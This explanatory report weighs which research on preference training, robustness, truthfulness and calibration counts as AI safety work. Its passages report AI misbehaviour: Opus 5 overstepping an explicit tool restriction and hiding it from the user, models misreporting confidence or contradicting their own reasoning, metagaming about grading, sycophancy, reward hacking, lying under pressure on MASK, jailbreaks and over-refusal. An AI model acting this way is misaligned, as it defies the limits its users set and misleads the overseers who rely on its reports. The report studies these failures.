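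Labellers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result was not just due to fitting one group's tastes.

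The experiment can be read as alignment research because it took a model that had only learned to predict text and made it do what people wanted. Fully fine-tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Most of InstructGPT's knowledge must therefore have come from GPT-3, and fine-tuning made it use that knowledge as the user asked.

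The experiment can be read as capability research because it made a product much more useful at little cost. A customer who wants an email rewritten doesn't care whether the earlier model lacked the ability or had it but didn't use it. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

Both readings are correct, but they rely on different measures. People liked InstructGPT's answers much more than GPT-3's, while scores on several standard language tests fell, so the gain cannot have come only from higher general capability. A higher preference score doesn't show that the model became safer, but the fall in invented information is direct evidence that it did. The evidence on other harms is weaker, since InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and was less toxic only when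 the researchers told it to be respectful.

The instructions to labellers also make it harder to interpret this work as alignment research. The researchers told labellers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, even if a request was potentially harmful, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They therefore trained the model for something slightly different from what they said they cared about most.

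#### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is what developers give up to make a model aligned, including any performance it loses on other tasks. If a model scores 70 on a reading test before fine-tuning and 66 afterwards, the tax on that test is 4 points. A high tax is a safety problem because developers and customers may choose a less aligned model to avoid it.

InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French to English. The researchers reduced the losses by adding a term to the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximise. In simplified form, it is the average of

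reward − β × log(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)) + γ × log P_new(ordinary text)

The reward model supplies the first part. P_old is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives to an answer, and P_new is the probability from the model in training. The second part therefore discourages the model from drifting too far from the imitation-trained model it started as. The third part rewards it for continuing to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. β and γ determine how much each part matters.

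Including the third part reduced the losses on every test, and InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still scored lower on translation and two reading tests. Increasing β instead did not fully remove the losses and reduced the reward considerably.

An alignment tax is a fall in ordinary test scores after safety training, while a rise is one of the capabilities externalities that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe. Someone worried about whether companies will adopt a safety method will welcome a rise, but someone worried about the pace of AI development may not. A paper on preference fine-tuning should therefore report the change in ordinary scores, whether they rise or fall.

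### Post-training in 2026

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, and RLHF is now only one part of it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the usual method has changed. In 2022 and 2023, developers mostly followed InstructGPT. By 2024, some open projects combined imitation, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning with such rewards central to its R1 model.

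Researchers call this last method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program awards 1 point if the answer is 77, without using any human preference. A program can't check an explanation of an economic concept this way, so a person or a model has to judge how clear and complete it is.

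The training algorithms can be the same in both cases. OpenAI researcher Josh McGrath makes this point in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* and says the difference is in the data. It would therefore make little sense to count every paper on reinforcement learning for language models as alignment research just because RLHF was once called that.

In 2026 many developers began training separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, coding and using software tools, then combining them into one general model. One reason is that training a model on everything at once can make it worse at one task as it gets better at another. To combine the specialists, developers have the general model write its own answers, then train it to move its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Lambert and Timbers report that DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's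 Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists, but Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 followed a simpler recipe.

Preference data is no longer central to the published recipes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so they didn't need a reward model whose errors might mislead the training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, says that preference tuning is good at shaping taste but not correctness, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work.

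When answers can't be checked automatically, models increasingly judge them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model, which turns an answer directly into a number. Instead, the language model itself judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. This requires only a small set of human annotations.

Developers still use human preferences, however. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, crowd workers help improve the company's models by choosing between answers, among other tasks. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that Nvidia saw "pretty massive gains" in Nemotron 3 Super from a traditional RLHF stage that followed several rounds of training with automatic checks. He suspects developers have abandoned some older methods partly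 because of fashion. Lambert guesses that developers still use some human preference data but rely much more on synthetic data. Most of this evidence comes from developers that publish their recipes, and the companies with the strongest models disclose less.

These changes make "RLHF" a poor category for an overview. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, has a stage called RLHF in which an existing reward model supplies every score and nobody collects new human judgements. A search for "RLHF" would find this paper but miss others that pursue the same goal with written criteria.

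### Recent failures of preference training

Sycophancy is unusual among the faults of language models because it often gets worse during the training meant to align them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research on Anthropic's preference data, which found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

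Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × reward), where s is how strongly training pursues the reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. If m₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and m₀ the average for correcting ones, the share after training is

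new share = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

If the model initially agrees 40% of the time, and the average multiplier is 1.5 for agreement (m₁) and 1 for correction, the share of agreeing answers rises to 50%. If it initially agrees only 1% of the time, the same multipliers raise the share to 1.5%, so a model that already answers confidently and correctly is fairly well protected. But under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can greatly raise m₁, even when correcting answers have the higher reward on average.

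To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the same selection method changed behaviour in opposite directions depending on the reward.

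Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts log(m₁/m₀)/s from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that number is positive. In the example above, with s equal to 1, this penalty is about 0.41 and the share stays at 40%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, since a model can endorse a belief by leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction, although earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

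They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because people may reward a model for sharing their own mistakes. Bai and colleagues collected data this way at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. Comparing the two methods would be a useful safety experiment even if it didn't produce a better chatbot.

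Results from newer models suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy, though progress is uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give excessively discouraging or moralising replies. When users pressed Claude Opus 5 to accept a claim that contradicted information it had, it gave in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview but less often than Anthropic's other recent models.

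Reward hacking is a broader failure, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers intended. *Rufus-Air* warns that a higher reward does not always mean a better answer, and describes reducing the reward for overlong answers to stop the model from earning a higher reward just by writing more.

Automatic checks don't remove the problem, since a program can pass a badly written test without doing its job. But as Shapira and colleagues point out, an automatic check that rewards a wrong answer has been specified badly, whereas a reward model that favours flattery may be reproducing people's preferences accurately. In that case, fitting the model more closely to the same data would not help.

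Anthropic researchers used AI summaries to inspect more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts and found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related warning sign, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Modern post-training mixes so many kinds of reward that neither finding can be attributed to preference data alone.

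### A procedure for sorting papers

Christiano's demand that research address an important failure is a good basis for sorting these papers, but a stated aim isn't enough. A compiler can check it with three questions:

1. What does the paper measure? Win rates, reward scores and task completion are measures of usefulness. Agreement with false beliefs and the breaking of explicit limits are failures that matter for safety.
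2. What is the baseline? The best comparison is the same model with and without the method, along with its scores on ordinary capability tests. A comparison with last year's model mixes the method with everything else that changed.
3. What failure does the paper address, and would it matter to someone who didn't care about the product's sales?

A paper belongs in the overview if it measures a safety failure directly and tries to explain, detect or reduce it. A paper with a weak baseline can still count as safety research, but not as evidence that a method made models safer. A paper that measures only usefulness belongs under capability research, even if its title contains "alignment".

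Some instructions describe what the user wants, such as a two-paragraph summary, and others limit what the model may do. Following the first kind better mostly makes a product more useful, while the second kind becomes more important for safety as models gain access to files, websites and payment systems. Following instructions more closely can also do harm, as when InstructGPT produced biased text on request.

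Here is how the procedure sorts four publications from 2026, taking only the relevant part of the three that cover a whole model:

| Publication | Measure | Baseline | Failure addressed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Agreement with false beliefs | Same model with less pressure towards high rewards | Training that rewards flattery | Safety |
| Anthropic, on Opus 5 and explicit constraints | How often the model ignores stated limits | Other Claude models | Agents that exceed their permissions | Safety, but no evidence for a particular method |
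| *Rufus-Air*, RLHF stage | Reward-model scores on chat prompts | Earlier points in the same training run | Overlong answers | Capability |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, judging by the model itself | Performance on tasks without automatic checks | Conventional reward models | Need for many human annotations | Capability, with a note about oversight |

The Anthropic entry, on instruction-following, reports that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one case, Opus 5 was told not to fetch web pages with a command-line tool. It mentioned the rule in its written reasoning, argued that the rule did not apply, then used the tool anyway and did not tell the user. A test that checked only whether it had retrieved the page would have counted this as a success.

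*DeepSeek-V4* is the most borderline case. A model that judges work people find hard to check could help with scalable oversight, and Christiano's list of projects he still favours includes getting better feedback by combining human and AI work. But DeepSeek presents the method as a way to get better performance from fewer annotations. A follow-up study would count as safety research if it planted errors in answers and compared how many the model and human judges caught.

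## Deciding about robustness and factuality

"Robustness" and "factuality" each cover several properties. Only some of these increase with general capability, so neither category can be counted as safety research, or ruled out, as a whole.

Toner and Acharya (2022) met this difficulty when they mapped the field for CSET in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They defined robustness research to include both deliberate attacks and incidental failures, but left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use the phrase across so much of machine learning. The robustness research they found was mostly about adversarial examples, which are deliberately crafted inputs.

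### Naturally hard images

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built a harder test, ImageNet-A, from unaltered photographs. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object, discarded those that a standard network called ResNet-50 classified correctly, and chose clear ones by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and kept 80.

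People classify about 90% of the 7,500 images in the final set correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, got about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same objects. Many mistakes came from shortcuts the classifiers had learned, such as associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 97.9% between ImageNet-A scores and ordinary accuracy, although ImageNet-A appears to test something different. The correlation is probably high because both require a model to name the object in a photograph. A model that recognises objects better in general will depend less on cues such as a feeder or snow. ImageNet-A also excludes only the images that ResNet-50 already classified correctly, so any better network has an advantage.

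The pattern also appears outside ImageNet-A. In *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), accuracy on unfamiliar data closely followed accuracy on familiar data for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other tasks. This held across different architectures, amounts of data and lengths of training. The link was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a set of tissue samples, so it is worth checking for on each new dataset.

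A new test can also hide this link. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) compares 962 models and finds that many of those below 80% on ImageNet scored almost zero on ImageNet-A. Above 80%, scores on the harder test rose quickly. Someone looking only at the weaker models would have seen ImageNet-A scores barely improve with ImageNet accuracy.

### Optimised perturbations

By contrast, resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. These attacks make small, carefully chosen changes to an image.

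Ren and colleagues based their vision robustness results on 63 adversarially trained models, whose training included altered images of this kind. Harder adversarial training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, so the negative figure may partly reflect how much protection each developer chose, and it doesn't show that accuracy itself makes a model fragile. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) describes an earlier experiment on ordinary networks, in which the more accurate of 18 ImageNet architectures were more vulnerable.

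Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a formula that helps explain why accuracy is not enough:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that a model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right until an attacker alters them slightly. Robust error is the sum of the two, so a model with a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 50% has a robust error of 60%. Halving the natural error lowers the robust error to 55% at best, unless the model also becomes less fragile on the inputs it already got right. If the newly correct 5% of inputs are fragile too, the robust error stays at 60%.

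#### Why adversarial training can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two goals can conflict, using an invented classification task. Each object belongs to one of two classes. One strong clue indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak clues are each slightly better than chance.

Averaging the weak clues gives more than 99% accuracy, so ordinary training relies on them. But an adversary who can shift every weak clue a little can make the average point to the wrong class, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. The strong clue is too large to overturn with such small shifts. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so its robustness comes with a loss of about four points of ordinary accuracy.

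If p is the reliability of the strong clue, then for any classifier on this task

accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

With p at 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is in the task itself.

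Real images need not work this way. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on other data. They also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, particularly on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the amount of data grew, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. A method can therefore improve one kind of robustness and reduce another, which is the best reason for an overview to list the kinds separately.

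### Robustness in language models

Older robustness tests for language models mostly resemble ImageNet-A. AdvGLUE takes standard language-understanding questions and adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, but the original questions already had a correlation of 61.7%, so the alterations did not separate robustness from capability. AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger attacks, had a correlation of 45.8%. On jailbreak tests, the correlations were weak or moderately negative.

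Ren and colleagues suggest that static tests are easier to use for safetywashing than dynamic attacks. AdvGLUE's alterations targeted models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are now obsolete, and a newer model may not share their weaknesses. This can't be the whole explanation, because the jailbreak tests also used attacks prepared on other models.

The difference between knowledge and behaviour probably matters more. AdvGLUE counts right answers, while a jailbreak test checks whether the model refuses requests it should refuse.

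A model can do well on jailbreak tests, as on other refusal tests, by refusing too much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated how well models did on each of their benchmarks. Models with higher estimates on two tests of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to have lower estimates on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).

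#### How robust are current models?

Wang and colleagues show that measured jailbreak resistance depends heavily on the attack. When they used a single well-known jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every forbidden request. When they averaged the results over three prompts, no model had a perfect score. After they controlled for capability, the developer accounted for about 57% of the remaining variation in the models' ranks, which fits the view that jailbreak resistance depends heavily on developers' choices.

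The 22 models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results don't show how robust the frontier models of late 2026 are. Neither do high scores on older tests, since Stewart and colleagues found that some of those tests are now too easy. A convincing robustness figure for a new model would cover several attack families, including attacks adapted to that model, and would be reported alongside the model's over-refusal rate.

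### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. If the model consistently represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney", it is inaccurate but honest. If it represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney" because its instructions give it a reason to mislead the user, it is dishonest. Calibration concerns the confidence the model attaches to its answer.

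Training a more knowledgeable model improves accuracy almost by definition, but it may leave honesty and calibration unchanged or make them worse.

### The history of TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) expected models trained to imitate human text to repeat the misconceptions behind their 817 questions. They called these answers "imitative falsehoods". A larger model imitates its training data more closely, so it might repeat these misconceptions more often. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model's answer was seven years of bad luck, while the smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

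The best result came from the largest GPT-3 model with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. With the standard prompt, truthfulness fell steadily as GPT-3 grew:

| Parameters | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
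| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

The last column makes the decline look less dramatic. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" and irrelevant remarks counted. Small models gave more answers like these. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed beyond 1.3 billion parameters.

Evasive answers don't fully explain the result, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models could not dodge the question. When the researchers changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The misconceptions, rather than the form of the questions, therefore seem to have caused the problem.

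#### Why the trend reversed

Ren and colleagues found that by 2024, more capable models were doing better on TruthfulQA. This change had already begun when Lin and colleagues added results for three newer model families to their paper. InstructGPT was trained on human preferences, and Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, was trained on more carefully filtered text. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. In all three families, scores rose again at the largest sizes.

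Anthropic's model provides the clearest evidence about the cause, because without the extra training it showed the same decline with size as GPT-3. So at that time, developers' methods did more to reverse the trend than scale did.

Later, more capable models did better even without preference training, since the link also held among base models. Better data may be one reason, and larger size may be another. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on tasks where larger models had done worse. Average performance fell with size at first, then recovered. They suggest that these tasks contain a tempting but wrong way to answer, which only sufficiently large models can avoid. TruthfulQA was not one of the tasks, but a popular misconception could tempt a model in a similar way. TruthfulQA's questions have also been public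 since 2021, so some later models may have seen the answers during training.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) warns that trends can reverse in either direction, so a property that improves with model size may later deteriorate. Even the early recovery would have been a poor guide to later progress. Extending InstructGPT's trend in a straight line implied that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues rightly expected faster progress.

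An overview that covers several years should judge each paper by the models available when it appeared. By that standard, the 2021 TruthfulQA paper belongs in a history of safety research because it identified a fault that got worse as models grew larger, but a 2026 paper that reports only a higher TruthfulQA score does not.

### Measuring honesty separately

Ren and colleagues wrote more than 1,500 examples for MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, and kept 500 of them private to detect developers fitting their models to the public ones. Each example has a checkable claim, the correct answer, a prompt that pressures the model to lie, and a set of neutral questions.

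*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. The remaining type tests whether the model will misstate a well-known fact.

The scoring has three steps:

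1. The model answers the pressure prompt. It also answers a neutral question three times and, if the claim is a yes-or-no matter, two indirect questions.
2. A second language model works out what each answer implies about the claim. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the example counts as "no belief".
3. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the correct answer to measure accuracy.

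"Belief" here means a consistent answer given without pressure, so the test doesn't depend on whether a model believes things as people do.

The paper lists lie rates for ten models. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6%. Highly capable models tended to be accurate on more than 70% of examples, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are useful mainly as evidence that a model can be accurate without being honest.

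Two checks supported the method fairly well. The automatic scores matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. After removing the pressure, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's result 83.6% of the time.

The headline honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. The score also doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model has no consistent belief on the question, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often. This may explain some of the negative correlation between honesty and training compute. The researchers also calculate lie rates that exclude examples without a consistent belief, which makes them fairer for comparing models of different sizes.

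Researchers can also use MASK to test a method on a fixed model. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively, but neither method came close to eliminating lies.

### Why models guess

Many false statements by language models are guesses rather than lies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

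Their explanation begins with pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but nothing about a person reveals their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain conditions,

rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of error in telling valid statements from invalid ones

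A model that would misjudge 15% of statements when used as a classifier should make errors at least about 30% of the time when it generates text, even if its training data contain no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right, so it scores 76 and ranks higher on a leaderboard, even though it made 24 false statements.

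Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, and doubt that a few extra hallucination tests will be enough. A test could, for instance, deduct three points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right would then earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, so guessing would raise the average score only if p were above 75%. Under this rule, the first model still scores 70, while the second scores 76 − 72 = 4.

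Preference training can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. But Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training has reduced some hallucinations, so its effect depends on what the annotators reward.

A more pessimistic view rests on a proof, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. That would make managing errors the realistic goal. But the proof only rules out answering everything correctly. A model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless. The practical problem is to make a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong and answer otherwise.

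Research on that problem has a good claim to count as safety research. A method can reduce false statements without giving the model new knowledge, and it may even lower the model's score on ordinary benchmarks. The hypothetical retrieval paper would have a better claim if its method also made the model decline to answer when the lookup system found no support.

### Calibration and the Brier score

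Whether calibration tracks capability depends on the measure. The Brier score is a common choice, and lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the average of

(stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

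A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

B: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

To see where the difference comes from, group the answers by stated confidence c, and let a be the share of answers in each group that are right. Then

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first average is the calibration term, which is zero whenever stated confidence matches the share of right answers. The second is the refinement term, which is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Two more invented models show how the terms can mislead:

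| Model | Share right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | Always 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 90% | Always 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| D | 60% | 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest, correctly in both cases | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model C is overconfident, yet its Brier score is much better than A's because it is more accurate. A developer could therefore train a more accurate model and report its better Brier score as better calibration. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models answering MMLU questions, better Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. For RMS calibration error, the square root of the calibration term, the correlation was only 20.1%. They found nearly the same contrast among image classifiers.

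They recommend RMS calibration error for both comparing models and comparing methods on one model. That is sound advice for comparing models, but the measure misses the difference between A and D. Both have zero calibration error and the same accuracy, yet D is much more useful because a user can tell from its confidence which answers to check. When accuracy is constant, an improvement in the refinement term is worth having. A paper on calibration should report the calibration and refinement terms, along with accuracy.

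Ordinary development can also make calibration worse. RMS calibration error was higher in chat models than in base models, so chat training seems to have made the models' confidence less reliable.

### Default verdicts

The verdicts below apply to papers whose main result is an improvement in the named property. "Count in part" means a paper counts only if it meets the stated condition. A compiler should depart from these default verdicts when a paper has better evidence, such as a comparison on a fixed model.

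| Sub-area | Evidence | Default verdict | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on naturally hard or unfamiliar inputs | 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy for ImageNet-A; similar patterns in Miller and colleagues | Count in part: only gains beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts | A car that recognises a sign in snow prevents crashes, whatever caused the improvement |
| Older tests with altered text | AdvGLUE tracks capability about as closely as the unaltered questions do | Do not count | Users do make typos, and a model that fails because of one can cause harm |
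| Resistance to optimised image perturbations | −41.8% correlation with accuracy; protection can cost accuracy | Count | Few accidents outside the laboratory involve such carefully chosen changes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Weak or moderately negative correlations with capability; large differences between developers | Count, if the paper also reports over-refusal | Companies have their own reasons to prevent embarrassing misuse |
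| Factual accuracy, including recent TruthfulQA gains | 81.2% correlation with capability among chat models | Do not count | A wrong medical answer is dangerous even if a better model would fix it |
| Honesty under pressure | On MASK, larger models were more accurate but not more honest | Count | Some prompts request falsehoods, so the test partly measures obedience |
| Abstaining when unsure | Common scoring rules reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues show | Count in part: only if false statements fall without a large loss of correct answers | Customers also want fewer invented facts, so companies may fund the work anyway |
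| Calibration | 20.1% correlation with accuracy for RMS calibration error, 95.5% for the Brier score | Count in part: only if calibration error itself falls | A model can have no calibration error and still give no hint about which answers are wrong |

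## Counting papers and people under narrow and broad rules

ETO's latest figures imply roughly 56,000 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, while a tracker released in 2026 found 2,328 papers at three machine-learning conferences over eight years. The two projects searched different sources and used different inclusion rules.

Other counters have used rules stricter or looser than either. *RAFT* (2021), a collection of text-sorting tasks for language models, includes one on safety research for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The task's instructions exclude any paper that would probably exist even if nobody worried about such systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a much looser rule in its first pass through papers on language models and generative AI, labelling a paper as safety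 and reliability work if the title or abstract contained a word such as "evaluation", "testing" or "control". Most papers on preference fine-tuning would pass this keyword test, but few would pass RAFT's.

### How ETO's classifier works

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. ETO then assembled 83 "labelling functions", simple rules for guessing an article's label. Most used keywords, other text patterns or dates, and the rest used membership in a cluster of similarly worded articles. ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74%.

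The functions' combined outputs provided rough labels for a larger set of articles, including 15,000 that the staff had not marked. ETO trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the English-language AI articles in its corpus. The classifier therefore learned from rules of thumb that ETO had checked against staff decisions, not directly from the decisions.

ETO's *Documentation* reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for safety articles in the validation set. If those rates held everywhere, a compiler could correct a total with

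estimated true total = articles flagged × precision / recall

For 45,000 flagged articles, this gives about 41,200 relevant ones. The flagged count would be nearly right because the roughly 12,100 articles flagged by mistake would be partly offset by about 8,300 relevant articles that the classifier missed.

Those rates can't hold across all AI research. Together with the classifier's overall score, they imply that about 31% of the validation articles were safety research and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. At that rate it would have labelled more than a tenth of all AI research as safety research, but it labelled only about 2%. The validation articles must have been unusually hard to classify, so the correction is only illustrative and the true error in ETO's total is unknown.

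People also found the definition hard to apply. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, and their labels matched the first set 75% of the time.

### ETO's totals

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, and 312% growth in output over the period. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022.

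ETO's newest data cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author (21% of the total) and 6,772 with a Chinese author (12%). Allowing for rounding, the American figures imply a total between 55,000 and 58,000, which is consistent with the Chinese figures. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI and medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles altogether. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%.

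Subtracting one release's total from another's is not a reliable way to find a single year's output. Combined with the 312% growth figure, the three totals would imply that fewer safety articles appeared in 2024 than in 2023. The conference data show rapid growth in 2024, so it is more likely that ETO revised its data between releases and that its sources are slow to add recent articles.

Semafor reported ETO's 2% as a sign that there was more talk about safety than hard data. It added that safety accounted for 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of those by Chinese authors. The article noted that ETO's definition was broad. The comparison between countries also calls for caution because, according to ETO's *Documentation*, the almanac leaves out work published only in Chinese, as well as commercial and military research that never becomes public.

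### Using a language model to sort conference papers

The 2026 tracker covers every paper accepted for the main programme at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, 55,794 in all. These are three of the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads each title and abstract and chooses one of four classes:

- AI safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems and misalignment
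- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

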